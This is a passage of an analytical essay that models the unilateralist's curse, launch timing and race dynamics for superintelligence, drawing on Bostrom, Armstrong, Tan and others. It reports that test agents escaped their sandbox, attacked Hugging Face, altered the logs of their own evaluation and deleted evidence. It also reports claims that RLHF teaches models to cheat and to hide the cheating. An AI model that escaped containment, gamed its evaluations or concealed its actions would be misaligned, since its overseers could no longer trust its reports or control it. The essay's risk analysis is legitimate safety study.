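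If the launcher differs from the rest only about how much risk is acceptable, the word "curse" fits less well. Someone who accepts a 33 per cent risk, and correctly estimates it at 20 per cent, has made no mistake by their own standard. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a launch has the same true value for everyone. Where people's values differ, the most willing actor still decides for everyone, but better evidence would not change that actor's mind.

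### An example with a risk of 20 per cent

Estimates like these are easier to use in the model as log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 20 per cent has −1.39 and 10 per cent has −2.20. On this scale, errors can follow a bell curve without producing a probability below 0 or above 100 per cent.

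Suppose that a launch has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that every actor would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. By the formula above, that threshold means L is nine times B, so launching has an expected loss as large as the gain from a success. Suppose also that the actors' estimates are spread around the true risk with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. About two-thirds of them then fall between 8 and 40 per cent.

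An actor launches if it puts the risk at 10 per cent or less. Its estimate must then be too low by at least 0.81 in log-odds, the distance from −1.39 to −2.20, which happens 21 per cent of the time under the bell curve. The chance that at least one of five actors launches is 1 − 0.79^5, or 69 per cent, and with ten actors it is 90 per cent. The calculation is the same as for the launches described earlier, with V = −0.81.

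None of the five actors has to be reckless for one of them to launch. The most optimistic of them typically puts the risk at about 7 per cent, which is lower than Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates but higher than the median estimate researchers gave in 2023.

How realistic is a standard deviation of 1? The survey from December 2024 suggests a wider scatter. Half of the researchers gave 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent gave at least 25, which is 1.1 higher in log-odds. In a bell curve, 26 per cent of cases lie more than 0.64 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation comes to about 1.7. The language models that Kauk questioned scattered much less, by about 0.5. Here is the example with each of these values:

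| Standard deviation in log-odds | One actor | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 24% | 42% |
| 1 | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| 1.7 | 32% | 85% | 98% |

The survey figure probably overstates how much laboratories' estimates would differ. Many respondents gave a quick answer to a vague question about the whole future of AI, while a company about to launch would have months of tests on one particular system. But estimates from people who work at the leading companies still differ widely, from Hubinger's 10 per cent to Williams's 70. A value of 1 is a middling assumption, and even then a launch twice as risky as anyone would accept goes ahead more than half the time once five actors can make it.

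If the actors also differ in how much risk they accept, a launch becomes even more likely. If their risk limits vary around 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, independently of their estimates, the combined variation has a standard deviation of 1.41. The chance of a launch then rises to 28 per cent for one actor, 81 per cent for five and 96 per cent for ten.

### Errors that the actors share

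All of this assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but real laboratories share staff and papers. Coxon worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Hinton and Bengio. When rivals pool their evidence, each should make smaller errors, but they will all share any error that remains in the common analysis.

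They also use similar methods. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding the answers people prefer and made modern chatbots possible. He now argues that such training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to hide it better. If he is right, unsafe models might pass safety tests at every laboratory that trains them this way.

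To see what shared error does to the model, split each actor's error into a part that all actors have in common and a part that is its own, with equal variance. Any two actors' errors then have a correlation of 0.5. Each actor alone approves a harmful launch as often as before, but the group behaves differently:

| Potential launchers | Chance of a launch with V = −1, independent errors | With a correlation of 0.5 |
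|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

Correlation between the actors' errors lowers the chance of a launch with five actors from 58 to about 41 per cent, because there are fewer independent chances for one of them to go wrong. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, the same correlation lowers it from 69 to 50 per cent. The curse is milder, but adding actors still makes it worse.

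Correlated errors, however, make the group's collective judgement worse, which limits what the actors can gain by consulting or voting. If errors are independent, a majority of the five wrongly favours the launch 3 per cent of the time. With the correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 11 per cent, and the chance that all five are wrong together rises from 0.01 to about 1.5 per cent. The average of their five estimates typically misses the true value by 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 for independent errors, and adding more laboratories cannot bring this below 0.71.

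The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation may rise as companies rely on AI to check AI. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will therefore need AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

Kauk's experiment shows that such reviewers can give similar answers. He asked his 241 models the AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction and loss of power, word for word, and repeated it five times. The middle 90 per cent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas the human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Models released after early March 2026 agreed with each other more closely than older ones. About 18 per cent of the explanations mentioned surveys,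 experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and plausibly reflect what people have written.

Five laboratories that each asked a different model would therefore get nearly the same opinion, but small differences could still matter. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent among the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent among the most expensive, so a laboratory with a limit of 10 per cent could get a yes from one and a no from the other. Kauk asked about AI in general, and reviewers that examined a particular system might agree less.

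### Where the model fits loosely

The formula treats all N actors as able to launch at the same time, but they won't reach that point together. In the interview that Mowshowitz discusses, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If one company got there well before the rest, only that company could launch at first. In the example, the chance of a launch would then be 21 per cent, rising to 37 per cent when a second company caught up and 50 per cent when a third did. The chance of a launch therefore depends as much on how long the lead lasts as on how many companies are competing.

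The systems would not be equally dangerous either. A launch by a careful company may be worth more than a launch by a careless one, so there may be no single V. If AIs ever took part in the decision to launch, a million copies of one AI would add roughly one opinion. Kokotajlo imagines each leading company running a million copies of each of its one to three smartest AIs, and counts about ten minds altogether, since copies of one AI have the same values.

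A second difficulty is that a launch might happen gradually. Companies and consumers already let AI agents answer emails and negotiate contracts. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing over "more and more power" as AI automates the economy. No single step looks like the launch of a sovereign, and nobody may ever estimate V for the whole process.

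Small steps can be safer if somebody checks between them. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the danger. But the steps towards a sovereign AI have no such system of trials, and each step is easy to approve. If a step's harm is only a tenth of the typical error in judging it, at least one of five laboratories will take the step 95 per cent of the time.

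A system might also act on its own before anyone decides to launch it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to MeteoWeb, whose account draws on Christiano's lectures, the agents reached the computers that ran their own evaluation and altered the logs to improve their scores. About 700 agents took part, and many deleted evidence of what they had done. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at full control. Mowshowitz doubts that many people believe such an incident could become irreversible, and thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on whether people believe this.

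Nobody at OpenAI approved that attack after judging that it would do more good than harm. Somebody did judge, too optimistically, that the test environment was secure, but that is a much narrower judgement than whether to launch. The number of actors still matters. If each of five laboratories had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system in testing, the chance that at least one of them did would be 23 per cent. Raising the standard for launching would not lower that figure, because a laboratory could lose control of a system that it had already decided never to launch.

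## Timing: why the first launch tends to come too early

A laboratory that decides not to launch its system this year can reconsider next year, perhaps with a safer system or better tests. Most potential launchers are therefore deciding when to launch rather than whether to, and laboratories that agree about everything else may still disagree about the date.

A laboratory that waits too long can launch as soon as it notices, losing only time, but a launch that comes too soon cannot be undone. Bostrom and colleagues describe a pause that was later lifted. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers together. Less than a year later, in February 1975, they agreed at the Asilomar conference on guidelines for going ahead.

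If several laboratories can each launch a superintelligence, the first launch happens on the earliest date that any of them chooses, even if the others would rather wait.

### The earliest of several dates

Suppose that the best year for a launch is 2040, because from then on further safety work would not be worth the delay. Nobody knows this, so five laboratories each estimate the best year and plan to launch then. Their estimates are 2034, 2037, 2040, 2042 and 2047. The average is 2040, but the first launch happens in 2034, six years too early, because the laboratory with the earliest estimate launches first.

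If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, the earliest of two estimates is on average 2.8 years too soon, the earliest of five is 5.8 years too soon, and the earliest of ten is 7.7 years too soon. Each figure is the average overshoot of the highest estimate in standard deviations, with the sign reversed, multiplied by five years.

With five laboratories, the chance that nobody launches before 2040 is 3 per cent. The chance that somebody launches more than five years early is 58 per cent, and the chance that somebody launches more than ten years early is 11 per cent.

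Two things could make the error smaller. Nobody can launch a system that doesn't exist, so if the first superintelligence arrived in 2037, the launch could be at most three years early. Any errors the laboratories share also bring their dates closer together. If the correlation between any two laboratories' errors is 0.5, the earliest of five dates is on average 4.1 years too early instead of 5.8, although all five may then be wrong in the same direction.

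### A new chance every year

Laboratories that keep reconsidering also get more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that V stays at −1 and that five laboratories each judge the launch once a year under the naive rule. The chance that at least one launches in the first year is 58 per cent, as before. The chance of a launch in later years depends on how long their errors last.

If each laboratory makes a new, independent error every year, five laboratories make fifteen independent judgements in three years, and the chance of a launch is 1 − 0.84^15, or about 92.5 per cent. If each laboratory instead repeats the same error every year, those that refused in the first year go on refusing, and the chance stays at 58 per cent. The middle column below assumes that half the variance in each laboratory's error stays the same from year to year and the other half is new each year.

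| Years of decisions | New errors each year | Half lasting, half new | Lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 58% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 58% |

Real judgements are probably somewhere in between. A chief executive's general view of the danger may change little from year to year, but test results and advisers change, and a new chief executive makes a new judgement even if the evidence is the same.

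A laboratory can reduce the problem by giving weight to its earlier judgements. If each of the five laboratories makes new errors every year but averages this year's estimate with last year's, the chance of a launch within two years is 64 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if each uses only its latest estimate. A single laboratory that uses only its latest estimate has a 58 per cent chance of launching within five years, the same as five laboratories each deciding once.

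### Safety work changes the value of a launch

The value of a launch, V, will probably change while everyone waits, because research may make the system safer and testing may show how safe it already is. Suppose V starts at −1 and rises by 0.5 a year, reaching zero after two years. If each of the five laboratories' errors stays the same from year to year, the chance that at least one launches before then is 84 per cent. If the errors are new each year, it is 93 per cent. The improvement makes waiting worthwhile, but it also leads more laboratories to judge the launch good while it is still harmful.

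The naive rule would lead to an early launch even if nobody made errors, because it compares launching now with never launching, when the real alternative is usually to launch later. If a launch is worth +0.1 today and would be worth +0.6 next year, a laboratory that knows both figures should wait, unless the year's delay loses more than 0.5. The best time to launch is when another year's improvement would no longer outweigh the loss from waiting, which can be well after V turns positive.

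### What a delay costs

Bostrom has assessed the harm of delay from two different moral starting points. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, considers how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. By one of its estimates, every second of delay loses the chance of about a hundred trillion lives. The paper still concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Such a future could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most 1 per cent of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

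That argument depends on counting people who do not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares a launch to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

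His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which implies about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, because the gain from success is 34 times the loss from catastrophe. The limit depends heavily on the gain in lifespan, and would be 33 per cent if a superintelligence added only 20 years.

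Bostrom then lets safety work lower the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. His formula for the best date implies that it comes when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

In each year of waiting, about 2.5 per cent of people die who might otherwise have lived for centuries, but the launch becomes safer for everyone else. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when it reaches 19 per cent. If the risk halves every year, that threshold is 3 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 69 per cent, because waiting does so little to reduce the risk.

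The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much the best date also depends on values. These are some of the waiting times for a launch that has a 50 per cent risk today:

| What counts | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
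| As above, with life twice as good after the launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| As above, with each extra year worth less than the one before | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the first column, four actors with identical information could pick launch dates up to 29 years apart, so a standard deviation of five years is not large by comparison. In the last column, their dates differ by less than a year. Fast progress on safety would therefore reduce both the problem of early launches and the danger of each one.

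In his fuller models, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after a superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where the system would arrive in ten years and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best launch date is 8.7 years earlier than under normal development.

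Bostrom also doubts that people could always revise a decision to wait. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban because those in charge could keep postponing the launch. He thinks competition between several actors would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body. A pause could also lead people to continue the work in secret, or let computing power build up so that progress afterwards is more sudden. For people who die during the wait, the delay is as irreversible as a bad launch.

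### Several launchers and one best date

In most of these calculations, one decision-maker sets the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing and that different actors want different dates. His numbers can show what happens when several actors each try to follow his advice.

In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the risk from launching starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best wait is 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 per cent. If five actors estimate that date with a standard deviation of five years, the first is ready to launch about 5.8 years early, when the risk is still 34 per cent. Expected remaining life, Bostrom's measure, then falls modestly, from about 910 years to 844. Launching 5.8 years after the best date would instead reduce it to 874 years, with a risk of 10 per cent. So even if only people alive today count, launching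 early is worse than launching equally late.

*Astronomical Waste* implies that the early launch is a disaster, because it raises the risk of extinction by 15 percentage points. But people alive today have a strong complaint about the late launch, because at current rates about 360 million people would die during the extra 5.8 years.

The short pauses that Bostrom favours are the easiest to lose through misjudgement. In one of his scenarios, launching an existing system immediately carries a 50 per cent risk, and the best pause, 1.3 years, reduces it to 26 per cent. If five laboratories' estimates of the best pause had a standard deviation of only one year, the shortest estimate would average less than two months, and a launch then would carry a risk of about 42 per cent.

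Safety tests may help a group less than they help the single decision-maker in his model. He assumes that a system with a given risk of catastrophe fails each test with that probability. In one scenario the tests raise the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. But a system with an 80 per cent risk passes one test in five. If five laboratories each had such a system and launched after one pass, the chance that at least one launched would be 67 per cent. If they required two passes in a row, the chance would be 18 per cent.

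### Replies to Bostrom's case for speed

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), writing that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. But Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, also reads the paper as mostly in favour of a rush, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He already worried that politicians might treat Bostrom's earlier work as a literal guide to policy, and he says the worry applies even more now.

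In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answered that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

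The critic's point has a large effect on the numbers. In the example with a 50 per cent risk, waiting another 5.8 years after Bostrom's best date reduces each living person's life expectancy by about 36 years and lowers the risk of extinction by 8.5 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile for anyone who values the survival of humanity, apart from their own lifespan, at more than about 420 years of life for each person now alive, which is less than a third of the lifespan that Bostrom expects a successful launch to bring.

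Another commenter pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. If the builders of a superintelligence made it obey only themselves, they might keep everybody else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation assigns people zero years of life after a failed launch and includes no worse outcome. Including one would lower the risk worth accepting, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad that outcome is.

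Several people asked why medicine could not extend lives without a superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity research would make a longer wait better, but said it had been slow so far. In one scenario from his tables, with an 80 per cent starting risk, the best pause grows from about 6 years to 18 if ordinary death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch. He also suggested that AI short of a superintelligence might speed up such research, which he takes as another reason to pause late rather than early.

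### Accepting more risk for an earlier date

Laboratories that accept different levels of risk will choose different launch dates, even if their forecasts are perfect. If everyone knows that the risk is 50 per cent today and will fall by a tenth of its value each year, a laboratory that accepts a risk of 10 per cent waits about 15 years. One that counts only years of life for people alive today, as in Bostrom's simplest timing model, waits 9.4 years. A laboratory that accepts 33 per cent waits just under four years, and its launch decides the date for the others, more than eleven years earlier than the most cautious laboratory would choose.

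The most willing actor may have a good reason for accepting such a risk. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so somebody who gives their interests extra weight would choose an earlier date. Self-interest can lead to the same choice. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. Such actors ignore what everyone else would lose through extinction.

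Safety research can backfire, and Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose that launching a system carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and that this risk will not fall. A laboratory that accepts a risk of up to 33 per cent will never launch it. If somebody then publishes a technique that lowers the risk to 30 per cent, that laboratory will launch at once, while those that accept only 10 per cent will still be waiting.

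## Rivals: launching because someone else might

A laboratory that holds back when no rival is ready to launch can expect the world to go on without a superintelligence, at least for a while. If a rival is ready, holding back may only change whose system runs. The laboratory can then have a reason to launch even if it correctly judges that its own launch would do harm.

The basic model leaves out rivalry because it assumes that every actor is an altruist and that a launch has the same value whoever makes it. The easiest first step is to drop the assumption of equal value and keep the altruism.

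### Altruists who distrust each other

Suppose laboratory A values its own launch at −1 and no launch at 0. Because it thinks laboratory B is less careful, it values B's launch at −3. A also believes that launching first would stop B, and that B will launch with probability r if A holds back.

Holding back then has an expected value of −3r and launching has a value of −1, so launching looks better once r exceeds one third. In general, the threshold is the harm of A's launch divided by the harm of B's. If B's launch looked ten times as bad as A's, A would launch at any r above 10 per cent.

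The limit is higher if waiting could lead to something better. If A could finish its safety work and make a launch worth +1 later, provided B didn't launch first, A would need r to be above one half to launch now. If A's launch didn't stop B, the world would get both systems, and A would have no reason to go first.

A can launch without making a mistake. If r really is 50 per cent, launching means a loss of 1 and waiting means an average loss of 1.5, so an altruist in A's position should launch. Under the curse, by contrast, somebody launches because they wrongly think the launch is good.

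But B can reason about A in the same way, so r depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose each laboratory knows that its own launch is worth −1 but doesn't know how much the other distrusts it. Each thinks the other is equally likely to see a rival's launch as two, four or eight times as bad as its own, and so to launch when r exceeds 50, 25 or 12.5 per cent respectively. Each also allows a 16 per cent chance, the figure for one laboratory in the basic model, that the other has misjudged its own launch as good.

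| Who each laboratory expects to launch | r |
|---|---|
| Only a rival that wrongly thinks its launch is good | 16% |
| Also a rival that sees the other's launch as eight times as bad | 44% |
| Also a rival that sees it as four times as bad | 72% |
| Also a rival that sees it as twice as bad | 100% |

An r of 16 per cent is above the limit for the most distrustful type of rival. Once each laboratory realises that such a rival would launch, r rises to 44 per cent, which is above the limit for the next most distrustful type, and so on, without any new evidence. In the end both laboratories want to launch as soon as they can, although both would prefer that nobody did. At most one of them can be right that the other's system is more dangerous.

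If the chance of misjudgement were 10 per cent instead of 16, even the most distrustful laboratory would wait, so the process would never start. A small difference in how reliable the laboratories seem to each other can therefore determine whether both wait or both rush.

Fear of rivals also makes the ordinary curse worse because, like optimism, it makes each laboratory more willing to launch. Suppose each of five laboratories thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will make a launch worth −3. Holding back then has an expected value of −0.6, so a launch worth −1 seems only 0.4 worse than holding back. The chance that at least one of the five launches rises from 58 to 88 per cent.

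### Teams that want to win

Real developers may also care about being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can speed up by skimping on safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability s.

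Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would be just as likely to succeed but its success would be worth e less. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

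s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take every precaution. The result is an equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive for three levels of knowledge.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
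|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk, as one would expect. The researchers were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut its precautions to stay ahead.

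In the race model, if enmity is zero, no team gains by beating another, so none has a reason to cut its precautions, and the disaster never happens. The unilateralist's curse can arise even without enmity, because well-meaning actors have to estimate whether a launch is good, whereas the teams in the race model know exactly how likely their AI is to succeed.

### A catastrophe that drops out of the decision

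The teams in that model take some account of the danger, since a disaster costs them the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when somebody deploys.

Two players can each deploy an artificial general intelligence. It is safe with probability π, and then the first to deploy wins a prize worth V while the other gets nothing. (In this part, V is the prize to the winner, and not the value to the common good.) If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Deploying costs I. The payoffs are therefore:

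first to deploy: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

other player: −(1 − π) × D

A player prefers to go first when the first payoff is larger. The term containing D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the player deploys once the prize exceeds I/π. A player who asked only whether deployment was worth its expected cost would require a much larger prize, (I + (1 − π) × D)/π.

For example, suppose I is 1, D is 100 and π is 80 per cent. A player in the race deploys for any prize above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected return only above 26.25. With a prize of 10, a player loses 13 on average by going first and 20 by letting the rival go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because both players would rush to deploy even though each expects a loss from doing so. A worse catastrophe widens the region, which would run from 1.25 to about 251 if D were 1,000.

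Society's threshold is even higher. Tan counts the loss once for each player, which raises the threshold in the example to 51.25. Counting the billions of people outside the race would raise it further.

He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds its fire avoids the war, so the worse the war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In his AI race, waiting does not protect a player, because the rival's failure would destroy both. He concludes that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would probably not slow the race unless it led governments to change the players' incentives.

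The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival deploys only with probability r, a player who waits escapes the catastrophe some of the time, and the prize needed to justify going first becomes:

(I + (1 − r) × (1 − π) × D) / π

In the example, the prize needed is 1.25 when the rival is certain to deploy and 3.75 when r, the probability that it deploys, is 90 per cent, so a one in ten chance that the rival would hold back triples the prize needed. The figure is 13.75 when r is 50 per cent and 26.25 when r is 0, the same as for a player with no rival. Tan accepts that he is describing the end of a race already under way, when the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice".

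He also assumes the two systems are equally safe, but a rival who deployed a year later might have used the year for safety work. If the rival's system would be 85 per cent safe, compared with 80 per cent for one deployed now, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 7.5.

### Whether a race is a form of the curse

If a player believes that its own system is safer, the catastrophe returns to the calculation and gives it a reason to hurry. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the value of going first:

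D × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success)

With D = 100 and I = 1, a player who thinks its system is 80 per cent safe and its rival's 79 per cent safe would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because the extra percentage point of safety is worth as much as the cost of deployment. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who have all justified building advanced AI partly by pointing to what others might build.

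Tan writes that this result formalises the unilateralist's curse. The two effects have different causes, though they can look alike from outside because in both a well-meaning actor launches something harmful on its own authority. The curse depends on errors of judgment and Tan's result depends on rivalry, so removing either one shows the difference.

| Question | Unilateralist's curse | Race |
|---|---|---|
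| What if every actor judges the danger perfectly? | Harmful launches stop | Harmful launches can continue |
| What if nobody fears or wants to beat a rival? | Harmful launches continue | Nobody has a reason to rush |
| Who launches first? | The actor most optimistic about the launch | The actor who most fears its rivals or most wants to win |
| Does sharing evidence about the danger help? | Yes, unless the errors are shared | Not if the actors already agree and still want to go first |

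Tan's main result is not a curse by any of these tests. His two players can know π and D exactly and still deploy. Going first may even be the right decision for the player with the safer system, if its rival would otherwise deploy.

His claim is stronger when the players have to judge who is safer. If two laboratories each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is mistaken. Suppose five laboratories are equally careful, but each overestimates or underestimates its own safety relative to the others. The laboratory that overrates itself most sees the strongest reason to launch first. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to a comparison between laboratories instead of to the value of a launch.

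### When rivals can both hold back

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. A side that races alone gets 4, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets something between 0 and 3.

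The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects this picture, which it traces to the argument that "if we don't build it, then they will." *The Manhattan Trap* instead calls the contest between states a trust dilemma, in which each side does better to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same.

Which description fits may depend on how large the danger is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

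By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, both can safely hold back. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 25 per cent, the dividing line is at c = 2. These are one country's payoffs on either side of it:

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
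|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Only the other accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the danger is small, a country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. When it is large, a country that expects its rival to be careful earns 6 by being careful too and only 5 by accelerating. This is consistent with Tan's finding that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because Tan considers a rival who is already going ahead, while Abraham and her colleagues also consider one who might not. In the two rows where the other country accelerates, joining it gains 2 whether c is 1 or 3, because the shared cost cancels, as in Tan's model. So even when the danger is large, two countries that each expect the other to accelerate will both do so.

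Abraham and colleagues extend the model to several rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. If c = 1, a one-off game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but over several rounds the countries can still hold back if careful development has a high enough payoff in each round compared with accelerating alone. The difference has to exceed about 0.11 when p is 90 per cent, and 1 when p is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI comes closer. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

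Company leaders can also watch each other and change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

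The result depends on the effective hazard of racing, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, the firms race. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g) × α. When the hazard is higher than that, slowing down is worth it even if the rival won't, so steady racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two values, the firms may race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

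With α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development. If it moves at nine tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's rival learns of its progress only when it releases a product, the firm can build up a lead before the rival responds. In the middle range, the firms can then keep pace only if the rival finds out after a short delay. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Firms that can respond can threaten to race if the other does, and that threat works only if they can see what the other is doing.

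Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how large the risk is. If they had to estimate it, the curse would return, because both would have to judge the risk high enough to justify slowing down. If the risk were that high and each firm independently had an 84 per cent chance of recognising it, both would do so 71 per cent of the time. With five such firms, all would do so only 42 per cent of the time, and one racing firm could be enough to make the others race too.

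### Using AI to stop everyone else

A careful laboratory might try to make sure that no rival can ever launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the case for this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, about five others will be able to as well. The leader would therefore have to use its own AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

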